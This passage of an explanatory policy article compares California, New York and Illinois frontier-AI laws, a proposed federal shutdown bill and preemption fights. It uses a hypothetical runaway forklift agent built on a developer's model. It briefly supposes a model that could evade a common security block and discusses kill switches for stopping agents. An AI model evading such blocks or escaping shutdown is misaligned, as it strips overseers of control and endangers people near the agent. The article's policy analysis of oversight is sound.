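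A kill switch would affect customers' agents even if the law required only developers to have one. If Larkfield turned off its hosted model, Dorsey's agent and every other agent using that model would stop. Suspending Tiller's account would be a less damaging response to one runaway forklift. Neither step would stop an agent running on downloaded weights. DIGIT probably could not require a kill switch by rule, because the extra requirements it may consider concern reporting and publication.

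New York lawmakers have more detailed plans. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the "RAISE Act 2.0", Senate Bill S10731. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, it would require major AI companies to:

- report every quarter on their computing resources and their use of AI to automate AI research
- assess risks every 90 days
- notify the state within 72 hours of a significant increase in risk or in research automation

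State-licensed independent examiners would check the companies, and regulators could restrict some computing activities when serious risks arose. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) also describes a bill about developers that would increase scrutiny of how they build models.

Under the bill, Larkfield might have to report a significant increase in risk if an incident at Dorsey revealed that Larkfield's model could evade a common kind of security block, even if nobody was hurt. If the bill's restrictions on computing covered running a model for customers, an order against Larkfield could also halt Dorsey's agent. Dorsey would have nothing to file in either case.

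The penalties would rise to as much as $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. If a first violation was a report filed 30 days late, it could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million under the present act.

The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on November 2. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January unless it passes first. The same applies to the TERMINATOR Act, which would build on the RAISE Act's safeguards, according to *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026).

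### What Illinois adds

Illinois has gone further than California and New York in checking developers. Its SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two acts and also puts the duty to report on frontier developers, so neither Tiller nor Dorsey has to report under it.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that this is the first such requirement in any state.

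An audit could affect customers' agents indirectly. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to suspend an account within 24 hours of detecting a break-in. If the audit covers compliance with the framework, the auditor could pick 100 alerts and check how many accounts Larkfield suspended on time. California and New York have no regular check of this kind. The auditor would still be examining Larkfield's conduct and could not require Dorsey to supervise its agent better.

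### Federal reporting in place of state reporting

Both states can let a developer report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's own. The state office must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.

If a federal agency adopted a ten-day deadline for reports, California could accept it because it is shorter than the state's own 15-day deadline, but New York probably could not because its deadline is 72 hours.

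Under the text from the New York State Senate, a developer that chooses the federal route must tell DIGIT and send it a copy of each federal report. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the RAISE Act. Even voluntary federal guidance would therefore bind a developer that chose to rely on it.

Neither state appears to have designated a federal standard yet. The federal guidance from October 2026 looks like a poor candidate because it covers only how agents are trained and evaluated. If a state designated it anyway, Larkfield could argue that it no longer had to report Dorsey's accidents. The state could reply that a developer satisfies the state duty only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, and that meeting a standard about testing cannot satisfy a duty to report a customer's accident.

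Federal contracts can also limit the reporting duty in California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Navy ran an agent on Larkfield's model under a contract that barred Larkfield from disclosing any accident, Larkfield might not have to report one to Cal OES. The RAISE Act has no such exception, but Larkfield could still argue that federal secrecy law overrode its duty in New York.

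### Could Washington cancel the state duties?

SB 53 expressly yields to any federal law that preempts it, meaning one that overrides state law on the same subject. The RAISE Act has no such provision, but under the US Constitution it must also yield to any federal law that preempts it.

President Trump has tried to curb state AI laws without waiting for Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and announced a task force to challenge state laws inconsistent with it (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York acts could be prime targets.

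An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for example by burdening interstate trade too heavily. No court appears to have blocked either act by early December 2026, and New York opened its registration portal in November as planned. The administration still held its view in September, when a White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

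Congress could settle the matter by passing a law, and the White House has published a framework asking it to. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the framework calls for preempting state laws that regulate "AI development", among others. Larkfield could argue that "AI development" covers all its state duties, since it has them only because it trained a model. A state could answer that a report about Dorsey's forklift concerns an accident after release, not development.

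A federal law limited to development might also leave states free to regulate agent companies. New York could lose its power to require a safety framework from Larkfield but keep its power to require Dorsey to report injuries. A federal law that barred all state regulation of AI would remove both powers. If that law set no federal duties, companies might not have to report critical safety incidents to any government in the United States unless an older law applied, such as the one on workplace injuries.

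### What Congress might require instead

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a federal bill that would require "covered developers" to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down a covered AI system", according to a news release that Spangler quotes. Going by that description, Dorsey would have no duty unless the bill defines "developer" unusually broadly. Larkfield might have to be able to cut off Dorsey's agent, depending on whether "covered AI system" means only the model or also the products that customers build on it. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first.

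OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible rules that Congress can later turn into a national standard. It calls this "reverse federalism". Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants the standard to include mandatory safety requirements and a way to pause development, and expects an opening for it in early 2027. If Congress modeled the standard on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it would probably copy their focus on developers. According to The Next Web, Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier, some companies that now want regulation had been trying to get rid of most state laws on AI.
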